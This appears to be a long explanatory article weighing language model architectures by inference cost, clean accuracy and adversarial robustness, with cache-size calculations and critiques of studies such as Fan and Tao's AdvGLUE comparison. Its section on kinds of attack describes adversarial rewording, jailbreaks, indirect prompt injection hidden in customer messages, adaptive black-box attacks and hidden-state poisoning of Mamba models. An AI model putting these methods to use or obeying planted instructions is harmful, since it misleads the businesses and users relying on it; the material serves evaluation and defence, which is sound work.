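# Choosing a language model architecture: inference cost, clean accuracy and adversarial robustness

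## Cost, accuracy, robustness and the architectures on offer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its architecture is the design that determines how it combines information across tokens and which of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights) it uses for each token. Architecture is separate from a model's size, training data and safeguards, although a buyer gets all four together. Anyone who deploys a model has to weigh what each request costs to serve, how often the model handles ordinary inputs correctly, and how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail.

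A company wants a model to sort incoming customer messages into complaints, refund requests, praise and spam. Most senders just want help, but a few will keep rewording a message until the model misclassifies it, because they want a refund they are not owed or want their advertising to reach a human inbox. The company can choose a standard transformer (the design behind most language models), a cheaper design with a small fixed memory, a blend of the two, or a compressed version of any of these. It can rule out every candidate that is not Pareto-efficient, meaning that some other candidate is at least as good on cost, accuracy and robustness and better on at least one of them. Several candidates will probably remain, and to choose among them the company needs to know how the three criteria affect one another. Researchers disagree about this. Some hold that efficient architectures give up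 little, and others that they are easier to attack. A third group thinks that robustness requires extra computation whatever the design, and a fourth that training and safeguards matter more than architecture.

### Where the time and memory go

A language model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that prefill determines how long the first token takes to appear, and decode determines how quickly the rest follow.

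Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. During prefill, the chip loads each weight once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode, it loads each weight for a single token and, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, does not reuse it until the next step. The arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data from memory.

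Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, quantifies the imbalance between how fast a chip computes and how fast it reads memory. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it needs roughly 295 operations per byte to compute at full speed. A model that generates text for one user does about one operation per byte, because each weight usually takes two bytes and is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A model with eight billion parameters has 16 GB of weights, and reading them takes the H100 nearly five milliseconds for every token.

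Serving many users at once helps, because one reading of the weights then does for the whole batch. It does not help with the second thing the chip has to read, which is the model's record of the conversation so far. In a standard transformer each token leaves behind, in every layer, a key (a list of numbers that later tokens compare themselves with) and a value (the content they take away when the comparison is close). The server keeps these so as not to recompute them at each step, and engineers call the store the key-value cache. Every conversation has its own. Its size follows from a short formula:

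cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. Heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. *KV-LTM* (2026) works the formula for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number: 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token. A prompt of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore needs 16 GiB, slightly more than the model's own weights. (In decimal units, for a round 128,000 tokens, the same sum gives 16.8 GB, which is why published figures for one model differ a little.)

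For the company with the customer messages, the cache may hardly matter. The cache for a 500-token message takes up 65.5 MB. A chip with 80 GB of memory, 16 GB of it taken up by weights, could hold the caches for over nine hundred such messages at once, ignoring working space, but for only three novels. Nearly all the work is prefill, since the answer is a one-word label. If the company later uses the same model to draft replies, or to process a customer's whole history first, decode and the cache start to account for most of the cost. The saving from an efficient architecture therefore depends heavily on how long the texts are.

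### Full attention and fixed memory

The growing cache is a direct consequence of how standard attention works. For each token the model computes a query, q, and compares it with the key k of every token so far. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give the usual form, in which the output for token t is a weighted average of the values v:

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

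Here d is the head dimension. The softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, which turns raw similarity scores into weights that add up to one. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in prefill. During decode, the number of comparisons per new token and the size of the cache both grow in proportion to the sequence length.

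Several designs keep attention but reduce the memory or reading time it needs. Grouped-query attention, which Llama-3.1-8B uses, lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) applies the same formula to Vicuna-7B, an older model without sharing, which has 32 key-value heads to Llama's 8, and gets 524,288 bytes per token, four times as much. Latent attention compresses each token's keys and values into one shorter list of numbers. Sparse attention keeps explicit keys and values, but each query reads only a selection of the earlier tokens. This saves reading time but depends on the selection including whatever the answer needs. Grouped and latent attention make the cache smaller per token, but it still grows with every token.

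Linear attention changes the mechanism itself. It replaces the term exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) with a product φ(qₜ)·φ(kᵢ), where φ is some simple function that the model applies to the query and to the key separately. The exponential ties each query to each key, so a new query means a fresh pass over all the stored keys. With the product, the query is a common factor that the model can take outside the sum. What remains inside, the sum of keys times values, does not depend on the query at all, and the model can build it up as the tokens arrive:

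Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)vₜᵀ, zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ), oₜ = φ(qₜ)ᵀSₜ / φ(qₜ)ᵀzₜ

Once a token's contribution is in S, the model can discard the token. S is a d × d table of numbers however long the text is, and z, which replaces the softmax denominator, is a list of d numbers. The total work now grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

Raschka sets the two memory formulas side by side in *Beyond Standard LLMs*. With a head dimension of 128, the fixed memory S holds 16,384 numbers per head. A key-value cache adds 256 numbers per head for each token, so it exceeds S after 64 tokens. In a model with the dimensions of the Llama example, the fixed memory would take about 8 MiB, while the cache would take 16 GiB at full length, or 2,048 times as much. Adding heads to the layers would increase the 8 MiB, but the total still wouldn't grow with the number of tokens.

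The catch is interference. Plain linear attention only ever adds to S, and a table with 128 rows has room for at most 128 keys that do not overlap at all. After that, associations begin to blur into each other. Newer designs therefore let the model forget. State space models, of which Mamba is the best known, do it with a gated recurrence, which Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, write as

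hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

The memory after token t is h, and x is the incoming token in numerical form. Aₜ sets how much of the old memory remains, and Bₜ sets how strongly the new token contributes to it. Another matrix, C, is used to compute the output from h. The new h overwrites the old one, so memory use stays constant.

If the gate A is treated as a single number and equals 0.99 at every step, a token from fifty steps ago keeps about 60 percent of its original strength. At 0.9, it keeps half of one percent. In Mamba, both A and B depend on the current token, so the model can keep an important fact through filler and clear its memory when the subject changes. But this also lets the text determine how much the model forgets. One token that pushed A down to 0.01 would erase 99 percent of the memory. This is a risk mainly when the text comes from someone who wants the model to give a wrong answer.

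Linear attention and state space models come from different traditions but are closely related. Mamba-2, as Tan and colleagues write it, updates a table of numbers in almost the same way as linear attention, except that it multiplies the old table by a gate. When the gate is 1, the two updates have the same form. The term "fixed-state model" covers both. Every earlier token may leave some trace in a fixed-state model's memory, but the model can't look up a particular one, whereas a full-attention model can look up any token still in its cache.

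### Hybrids

A hybrid model alternates fixed-state layers with full-attention layers. A few full-attention layers, which keep an exact record of the text, are meant to handle lookup, while the fixed-state layers are meant to carry the gist using fewer computing resources. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) describes two current families with different proportions. Qwen3.5 has three fixed-state layers for each full-attention layer, while two of the Granite 4.0 models have only four full-attention layers out of 40. Other designs mix the two mechanisms within a layer, giving some heads full attention and the others a fixed state.

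The cache formula still applies to a hybrid, but only the full-attention layers count. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives the figures for Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, 16 of them with full attention. Each of these 16 has 4 key-value heads of dimension 256, so the cache takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token, or 8 GiB at 131,072 tokens. With full attention in all 64 layers, it would take 32 GiB. The fixed-state layers need a separate, constant amount of memory for each conversation. A hybrid's memory therefore still grows linearly with the length of the text, in this case at a quarter of the full-attention rate.

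| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Stored per layer and token | Cache per token | Worked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32 of 32 | 32 key-value heads × 128 | 512 KiB | *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 of 80 | 8 key-value heads × 128 | 320 KiB | *KV-LTM* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 8 key-value heads × 128 | 128 KiB | *KV-LTM* |
| DeepSeek-V2 (latent attention) | 60 of 60 | one list of 576 numbers | 67.5 KiB | Singh |
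| Qwen3.6-27B (hybrid) | 16 of 64 | 4 key-value heads × 256 | 64 KiB | *Minima-KV* |

Neither the label "efficient architecture" nor the parameter count is a reliable guide to memory use. DeepSeek-V2 keeps full attention in every layer, yet its cache is about as small as the hybrid's. Llama-3.3-70B has nearly nine times the parameters of the smaller Llama model in the table but needs only two and a half times the cache. The formula is short enough for a buyer to calculate the cache size of each candidate.

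### Fewer parameters per token, fewer bits per parameter

Mixture of experts limits the arithmetic per token. Between its attention layers, a transformer has large blocks of weights that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient designs, calls this conditional computation, which lets a model's capacity grow a great deal while the arithmetic per token grows much less. Tan and colleagues list one such model, Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The active count determines the arithmetic, but all the parameters must be held in memory because the next token may need any of the experts. At two bytes each, Kimi K3's parameters would fill seventy 80 GB chips. The design does not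 change the size of the key-value cache. Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier mixture of experts, has the same number of layers and key-value heads as Llama-3.1-8B, and the same cache per token.

Ternary weights make a model's parameters smaller. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so multiplying by it amounts to subtracting the input, skipping it or adding it. How much time this saves depends on the hardware, since today's AI chips already have special circuits for fast multiplication. Each weight can be stored in two bits instead of the usual sixteen, so eight billion of them would fit in 2 GB. In *Towards Resilient and Efficient LLMs*, Fan and Tao (2024) compare three models, one of which, MatMul-Free LM, has ternary weights. It also replaces standard attention with a variant of the gated recurrent unit, an older kind of network with a fixed memory, so comparing it with a transformer tests both changes at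 once.

Quantization, by contrast, usually starts from a finished model and stores its numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the weights of the eight-billion-parameter model from 16 GB to 4 GB, and since decode speed depends on how many bytes the chip has to read, it can also make the model faster. Quantizing the cache reduces the 16 GiB of the earlier example to 8 GiB at 8 bits, 4 GiB at 4 bits and 2 GiB at 2 bits, plus a little for bookkeeping. The drawback is rounding error. Four bits allow sixteen levels, and if the numbers in a group lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.13 apart. If the group also contains a single outlier of 10 and the range is stretched to ±10, only two of the sixteen levels fall between −1 and 1. Singh notes that keys contain such outliers, concentrated in certain positions, while values are less prone to them. Good quantization schemes therefore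 give those positions their own scale. Quantization can be combined with any of the architectures above, which is convenient for the company but makes it harder to work out which change caused which effect.

### Measuring accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that a model handles correctly. Adversarial robustness is how well the model handles inputs chosen to make it fail. It has no single measure, but two are common in classification tests, and they can give conflicting results.

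Suppose the company tries a model on 1,000 messages and it sorts 900 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 90 percent. Testers then reword all 1,000 to mislead it, and it sorts 630 correctly. The accuracy degradation percentage, which Fan and Tao introduced, is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, here (90 − 63) / 90, or 30 percent. The attack success rate is the share of messages sorted correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong under it. If 290 of the original 900 become wrong and 20 of the other 100 become right, the attack success rate is 290 / 900, or about 32 percent.

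A small gap like that matters less than the fact that both measures are relative to a model's clean accuracy. If a second model scores 80 percent on clean messages and 60 percent under attack, its degradation is 25 percent, so it looks more robust than the first. Yet the first still sorts more of the hostile messages correctly, 63 percent against 60. Which model is better depends on whether the company cares about the drop or the remaining errors, and for sorting messages it is probably the errors. Because the degradation percentage needs only two accuracy figures, testers can also compute it from two different sets of messages, and part of the drop may then just mean that the second set was harder.

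When the attacker wants forbidden output instead of a wrong label, attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. This rate is not comparable with the rate for wrong labels. A model that refused every request would score zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how useful the model is on ordinary requests.

### Kinds of attack

A misclassification attack changes an input so that the model gives it the wrong label. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this evasion and the altered input an adversarial example. The change may be as small as a typing error or a synonym, or it may be a whole distracting sentence. In the company's case, the attacker is the advertiser whose message reads like a complaint.

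A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get the model to fulfil a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are a concern for a model that writes free text to the public, but there is little to jailbreak in a model that can only output one of four labels.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text. NIST compares this to the flaw behind decades of database attacks, in which a program treats data as a command. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as a web page, a document or, here, a customer's message, hoping that the model will follow them instead of doing the user's task. The damage depends on what the model can do. A sorter that follows a planted instruction misfiles one message, but an agent with access to the refund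 system might pay out money.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute which change to the input would do the most harm. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. NIST also describes a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Le Mercier and colleagues describe the black-box attacker as an ordinary chatbot user, and say the white-box attacker might be anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. A company that runs such a model on its own servers, often to save money, should assume that a determined attacker can practise on an identical copy. Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence, since inputs that fool one model sometimes fool another.

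The last distinction, between static and adaptive attacks, concerns effort. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs prepared in advance, without reference to the model under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker or a program tries an input on that model, observes what happens, revises the input and tries again. The sender who keeps rewording a refund request is doing this by hand. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes this distinction, and its adaptive attacks are black-box, so adapting to a model does not require its weights.

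Static tests take few resources to run and give every model the same questions. Adaptive tests come closer to what a motivated attacker does, but they take far more resources, and a low attack success rate is hard to interpret because the search may have been weak. In *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, the researchers ran an automated adaptive attack on their model, but the search never got a signal to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. They declined to report those runs as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to static attacks.

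## The view that efficient architectures give up little accuracy and no robustness

The most optimistic of the four views is that a company can choose a cheaper architecture and lose little accuracy and no robustness. The accuracy claim has fairly strong support, because developers of large hybrid models had to compare designs before committing to one, and some have published the results. The robustness claim relies mostly on one small 2024 comparison by Fan and Tao, whose tables contain several mistakes.

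### A hybrid and its full-attention twin

Two released models usually differ in size, data and training as well as architecture, so any of these could explain a gap between their scores. A better test is to train both designs from scratch in the same way, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in *Kimi Linear*. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active per token. The full-attention baseline used latent attention in every layer, so it was already economical with memory. The other two were hybrids with three fixed-state layers for each layer of latent attention, and each hybrid used a different kind of fixed-state layer.

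The newer kind, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces the interference that plagues plain linear attention. It updates its table of numbers S by

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

First, Diag(αₜ) multiplies each row of the old table by its own number between 0 and 1, so the model can forget some features faster than others. The factor in brackets, where I is the identity matrix, then removes a share β of the value that the table already holds for the new key. The last term adds the same share of the new value. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value replaces the old one. The other hybrid used Gated DeltaNet, which makes the same correction but has a single forgetting rate per head.

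| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge (before fine-tuning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (before fine-tuning) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| EvalPlus, programming | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| LiveBench, mixed tasks | 45.7 | 46.4 | 45.2 |
| RULER, retrieval from long texts | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
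| Frames, questions that draw on several articles | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| LongBench v2, reasoning over long texts | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that Kimi Linear, a hybrid, beat full attention by a sizeable margin on every task. The tables in *Kimi Linear*, however, show full attention ahead on EvalPlus and LiveBench after fine-tuning and on three of the eight long-text scores, by between 0.5 and 1.7 points. Kimi Linear still won most of the comparisons, some by four points or more, and none of its losses looks serious. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid did less well, with a long-text average below that of full attention, so the choice of fixed-state layer in a hybrid matters.

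The ratio of fixed-state to full-attention layers matters too. In a smaller experiment, the Moonshot researchers varied this ratio and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.77 with full attention in every layer. It was 5.66 with one fixed-state layer per full-attention layer, 5.65 with three and 5.70 with seven. With fifteen, it rose to 5.82, worse than with no fixed-state layers.

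The savings depend on length, as the cache formula would suggest, and a company sorting 500-token messages would see none of them. Because only one layer in four keeps a cache, the cache is up to 75 percent smaller. For prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the hybrid and its twin took about the same time. At a million tokens, the hybrid was 2.9 times as fast in prefill and, when it served a single conversation, 2.2 times as fast in decode. Moonshot advertises a larger speedup of about six times, which comes from filling the memory freed by the smaller cache with more conversations. This cut the time per token from 11.48 milliseconds to 1.84.

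The comparison is less clear for much larger models. The researchers also fitted curves to the prediction error of models with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and estimated that the hybrid used training compute about 1.16 times as efficiently. The curves are 2.3092 × C^−0.0536 for full attention and 2.2879 × C^−0.0527 for the hybrid, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Full attention has the slightly steeper curve, so the two would cross at around C = 30,000, roughly two thousand times the compute of the largest model in the experiment. Rounding in the exponents alone could move the crossing to anywhere from about 10,000 to 110,000, and the predicted errors there differ by a fraction of a percent. The crossing is therefore very weak evidence that full attention does better at scale, but it is a reason not to assume that the 1.16 estimate holds for a model trained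 with thousands of times more compute.

Moonshot still built the bigger model, Kimi K3, which Raschka describes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as essentially a production version of Kimi Linear with nearly sixty times the parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives its release date as 27 July 2026 and places full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one. Using the design in a flagship model suggests that Moonshot is confident in it, but Moonshot has not published a full-attention K3 for comparison. Another developer has since adopted the same fixed-state layer, Kimi Delta Attention, in the same three-to-one ratio to full attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes that developer's model of the same name, reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters raised scores by 2 to 6 points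 in mathematics and 5 on MMLU-Pro. These results support Moonshot's choice of fixed-state layer but do not compare it with full attention.

### What other hybrids add

NVIDIA has gone further than Moonshot in replacing attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers. The models range from 31.6 billion parameters in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) to 550 billion in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). NVIDIA reports leading accuracy and higher throughput (tokens generated per second) than transformers of similar size, but it compares finished products rather than architectures alone.

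Throughput comparisons between models are hard to interpret. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the 120-billion-parameter Super model has 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5 on a workload of interactive agents. Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, so the figure doesn't show how much a hybrid saves over full attention. On the same kind of workload, quantizing Super from 16 bits to 4 multiplied its throughput by 2.43, while the median benchmark score stayed at 99.6 percent of the original. A change of number format alone can therefore raise throughput as much as a change of model.

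Training can have an equally large effect on accuracy. Super scored 33.5 on a million-token version of RULER after NVIDIA trained it on software engineering with texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Another 9 billion tokens of long-text training brought the score back to 81.0, with no change in architecture. Kimi Linear's three-point lead on the shorter version of RULER is small by comparison, and it would be impossible to attribute to architecture without a model of a different architecture trained on the same recipe.

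Some evidence on IBM's Granite 4.0 comes from outside the company. Zeng and colleagues gave two Granite and two Qwen3.5 hybrids a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. All four models answered correctly at least 99 percent of the time, including the Granite models, which have few full-attention layers. Because the list was so short, this result establishes little about long documents.

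Disabling the first fixed-state layer cut the models' accuracy to 5 percent or less, even with all the full-attention layers intact. When the output of one group of fixed-state layers was copied from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, the larger Qwen model answered the wrong question in 97 to 99 percent of cases. The fixed-state layers therefore work out what to look up, so the usual account, in which full attention does the lookup and the fixed state carries the gist, is too simple. Adding a few attention layers can restore a hybrid's accuracy on ordinary text and still leave its lookups dependent on a fixed-state memory that an attacker may be able to corrupt.

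### MiniMax's return to full attention

On 30 October 2025, the day Moonshot's researchers posted their results, another Chinese developer, MiniMax, published the opposite conclusion. MiniMax had already built a large hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, but returned to full attention for M2, a mixture of experts with 62 layers and 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*). When users asked why, MiniMax (2025) answered that efficient attention still had some way to go before it could clearly beat full attention in an industrial system.

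*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the company's reasons in more detail. During the development of MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrids seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and the long-text test LongBench. At a larger scale, they were clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to combine several facts to reach an answer. The software for linear and sparse attention was also less mature than that for full attention, so some of the theoretical saving was hard to achieve.

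For M2, MiniMax again tested more efficient alternatives to full attention, including sliding-window attention, in which each token looks back only at a fixed number of recent tokens. In pre-training, every alternative did worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt. On tests within 32,000 tokens, the differences were small and mixed. The sliding window matched or beat full attention on some instruction-following tests, while full attention did better on knowledge-heavy tests.

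The two companies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. MiniMax-Text-01 used Lightning Attention, a different kind of linear attention from Moonshot's, and Moonshot's Gated DeltaNet hybrid also fell behind full attention on long texts. M2 has about three times as many active parameters as Kimi Linear, and the problem MiniMax describes appeared only in larger models. Kimi Linear's losses included a 1.7-point loss on Frames, which consists of multi-hop questions. That margin is too small to rely on, but a loss there is what one would expect from MiniMax's experience.

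MiniMax soon moved from full attention to sparse attention for its next model, M3, as VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports. Sparse attention saves computation without going back to a fixed memory, so the company seems to have objected to the particular shortcuts it had tried.

The optimistic view of accuracy looks roughly right for well-made hybrids. It holds up least well for large models doing multi-step reasoning over long material. This exception would hardly affect a model that sorts short messages, but it could matter a good deal for an agent that reads a customer's whole history and decides on a refund.

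### Three small models on altered text

All of Moonshot's benchmarks used ordinary inputs. Fan and Tao tested efficient models on hostile inputs, and their tests resemble the company's message sorting quite closely. They compared three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each pre-trained on 100 billion tokens of the public SlimPajama dataset. Transformer++ was the full-attention baseline. The Gated Linear Attention (GLA) Transformer has a fixed-size memory with a forgetting gate, and MatMul-Free LM combines a fixed-size memory with ternary weights.

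The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on four classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks were to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two Quora questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). They trained all three models with the same settings, for at most one pass through the data.

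They then tested the models on AdvGLUE, a static set of adversarial examples for the same tasks. Word-level attacks change individual words, for instance by misspelling them or swapping in synonyms. Sentence-level attacks rephrase a sentence or add distracting material. Both alter existing GLUE examples, so the study could report attack success rates for them. The human-level examples have no unaltered counterpart, so the study reports accuracy instead.

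The table shows the averages printed in the study. Where recalculating an average from its four task scores gives a different result, that result is in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Transformer++ | GLA Transformer | MatMul-Free LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory during fine-tuning | 57.8 (58.2) | 47.8 (48.4) | 43.2 (44.4) |
| Clean accuracy on GLUE | 85.8 (85.1) | 83.6 (83.5) | 83.5 (83.4) |
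| Accuracy on AdvGLUE | 72.3 (72.2) | 74.2 (74.1) | 72.9 (72.7) |
| Accuracy degradation | 15.7 (15.1) | 11.2 (11.3) | 12.7 |
| Attack success rate, word level | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Attack success rate, sentence level | 16.3 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Attack success rate, both levels | 9.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Accuracy on human-level examples | 17.1 | 32.2 | 17.8 |

On these figures, the efficient models score about two points lower on clean accuracy, do as well or slightly better under attack, and use less memory. Fan and Tao conclude that GLA strikes an effective balance and that efficient models suit applications where both resources and robustness are critical. They still recommend models like Transformer++ where accuracy on ordinary inputs matters most.

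### Checking the tables

The most visible error is in the average clean accuracy of Transformer++, which is printed as 85.8. The model's four scores are 93.2, 84.9, 83.3 and 78.8, which average 85.05. Because degradation is measured from clean accuracy, the error overstates the model's drop in accuracy, giving 15.7 percent instead of 15.1 percent.

GLA's degradation figures for the individual tasks contain larger errors. On QQP its accuracy fell from 83.6 to 81.5, a degradation of 2.5 percent, but the table gives 0.4. On MNLI the figure should be 4.6 percent instead of 3.1. For SST-2 the table gives 27.5, which is the drop in percentage points; dividing it by clean accuracy gives a degradation of 29.7 percent. All three errors understate GLA's degradation. With the correct figures, GLA no longer has the lowest degradation on every task, because MatMul-Free LM's is slightly lower on MNLI,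 at 4.4 percent.

The overall ranking stays the same after these corrections, but the margins are modest. GLA's accuracy on AdvGLUE is 1.9 percentage points higher than Transformer++'s, and MatMul-Free LM's is only 0.6 points higher. Differences this small could be due to chance if the test set is small.

More seriously, each degradation percentage compares accuracies on two different sets of questions. Clean accuracy comes from the GLUE development set, while adversarial accuracy comes from AdvGLUE, which contains altered versions of some of those examples plus the new human-level ones. The three models' attack success rates, which do not have this problem, are within one percentage point of each other.

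GLA's largest advantage is on the human-level examples, where it gets 32.2 percent right and the other two models get 17 to 18 percent. All three scores are below chance, because the tasks have two or three labels and random guessing would get at least a third of the answers right. A score as low as 17 percent means that something in the examples reliably leads the model to the wrong label. GLA may be better at resisting this misleading cue, or it may not detect it, which would bring its answers closer to guesses and raise its score. The study has no experiment that distinguishes these explanations.

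The memory column also measures fine-tuning rather than inference. During fine-tuning, a GPU holds the weights, a gradient for each weight, the optimizer's running averages and the intermediate results for a batch of examples. A server that only answers requests doesn't store gradients or running averages. The ranking might well be the same for inference, and ternary weights should help more there than in training, where the model needs higher-precision copies of its weights to make small adjustments. But the study reports no latency, throughput or memory use for inference. It also gives memory as a percentage of an Nvidia A100's without specifying whether the chip was the 40 GB or 80 GB version.

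### Which transformer, and why the results came out as they did

The baseline may also not have been the model that Fan and Tao describe. They describe Transformer++ as an encoder-decoder design from 2020 in which half the attention heads use convolution, a technique that combines each word with its neighbours. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023), which introduced GLA, uses the same name for the architecture of Meta's Llama models. Its researchers trained Transformer++ and GLA models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama, the same size and data as in the later study. The baseline was therefore probably an ordinary Llama-style transformer. That would make the comparison more useful to a buyer today, but it would also mean that Fan and Tao's description and part of their explanation concern a model they did not test.

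The GLA paper also helps in judging the accuracy half of the view, because GLA has no full-attention layers that could make up for lost accuracy. On six common-sense and language tests, GLA averaged 51.0 percent and Transformer++ averaged 50.9. GLA did much worse on two tests of extracting information from documents, scoring 19.9 percent against 27.4 on one and 50.6 against 66.6 on the other, but did better on a third test, of reading comprehension, with 42.6 against 31.5. A model with only a fixed-size memory can therefore match a transformer on short questions and still be a poor choice for finding an order number in a long email.

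Fan and Tao offer explanations for their robustness results, but say these come from looking at the architectures and need further experiments. They suggest that GLA's gate filters out noise and keeps the model focused on the important parts of the input. They say the complexity of Transformer++ helps it learn patterns but may make it sensitive to small changes. For MatMul-Free LM, they suggest that removing matrix multiplication obscures the gradients that word-level attacks use to find the most damaging changes to the input. But AdvGLUE is a fixed set of examples, produced without computing gradients on MatMul-Free LM, so obscuring those gradients could not have protected the model in this test.

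*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) partly tests the idea about gating in a much simpler setting. It compares three-layer models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of which contain outliers. The accuracy of plain linear attention fell sharply once more than half the examples contained outliers. Accuracy fell much less for Mamba, which has a gate, so gating does seem to help a fixed-state model ignore bad input. But standard softmax attention also avoided the sharp drop and came close to Mamba's accuracy. Gating may fix a weakness of linear attention that ordinary transformers don't have, which would not explain why GLA should be more robust than a transformer.

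### State space models trained against attacks

Around the same time, Qi, Luo and colleagues (*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, 2024) studied how well fixed-state models learn to resist attacks through adversarial training. At each step, this method alters the input to mislead the model and trains it to give the right answer anyway. The models were tiny image classifiers that read pictures one pixel at a time, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

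On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, models given ordinary training had clean accuracies of 70 to 79 percent, but none kept more than 1 percent under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. Adversarial training improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. With one common method, the accuracy of S4, an early state space model, rose from 1 to 31 percent under AutoAttack, while its clean accuracy fell from 79 to 65 percent. The clean accuracy of Mega, which combines a state space model with attention, fell less, from 79 to 73 percent.

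The researchers conclude that attention gives the best trade-off, and they offer a reason from their mathematical analysis. In a state space model with fixed parameters, a disturbance carries forward from step to step, and the total output error has a lower bound that rises with input length. Mamba's parameters depend on the input, which removes this bound but also allows errors to explode. Attention can bring the attacked and clean outputs closer together by rescaling them.

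The results table supports this claim only in part. With a second training method, TRADES, Mega had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 37.5 percent. With the first method, Mega had the lowest of the five designs, at 25.8 percent, and Mamba had the highest, at 33.1 percent. Mega also overfitted to the attacks used in training, which were simpler than AutoAttack. Its accuracy on test images under those attacks peaked at 40.5 percent and then fell to 30.7 percent as training continued.

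Qi and colleagues then added a small scaling step to a state space model without attention. With TRADES, the model reached 37.6 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, level with Mega, and 69.4 percent on clean images, compared with Mega's 71.0. This supports the optimistic view better than a raw comparison of architectures would, because it suggests that a change that adds little computation can provide most of the robustness that attention adds. It is still unknown whether the change would work in a language model.

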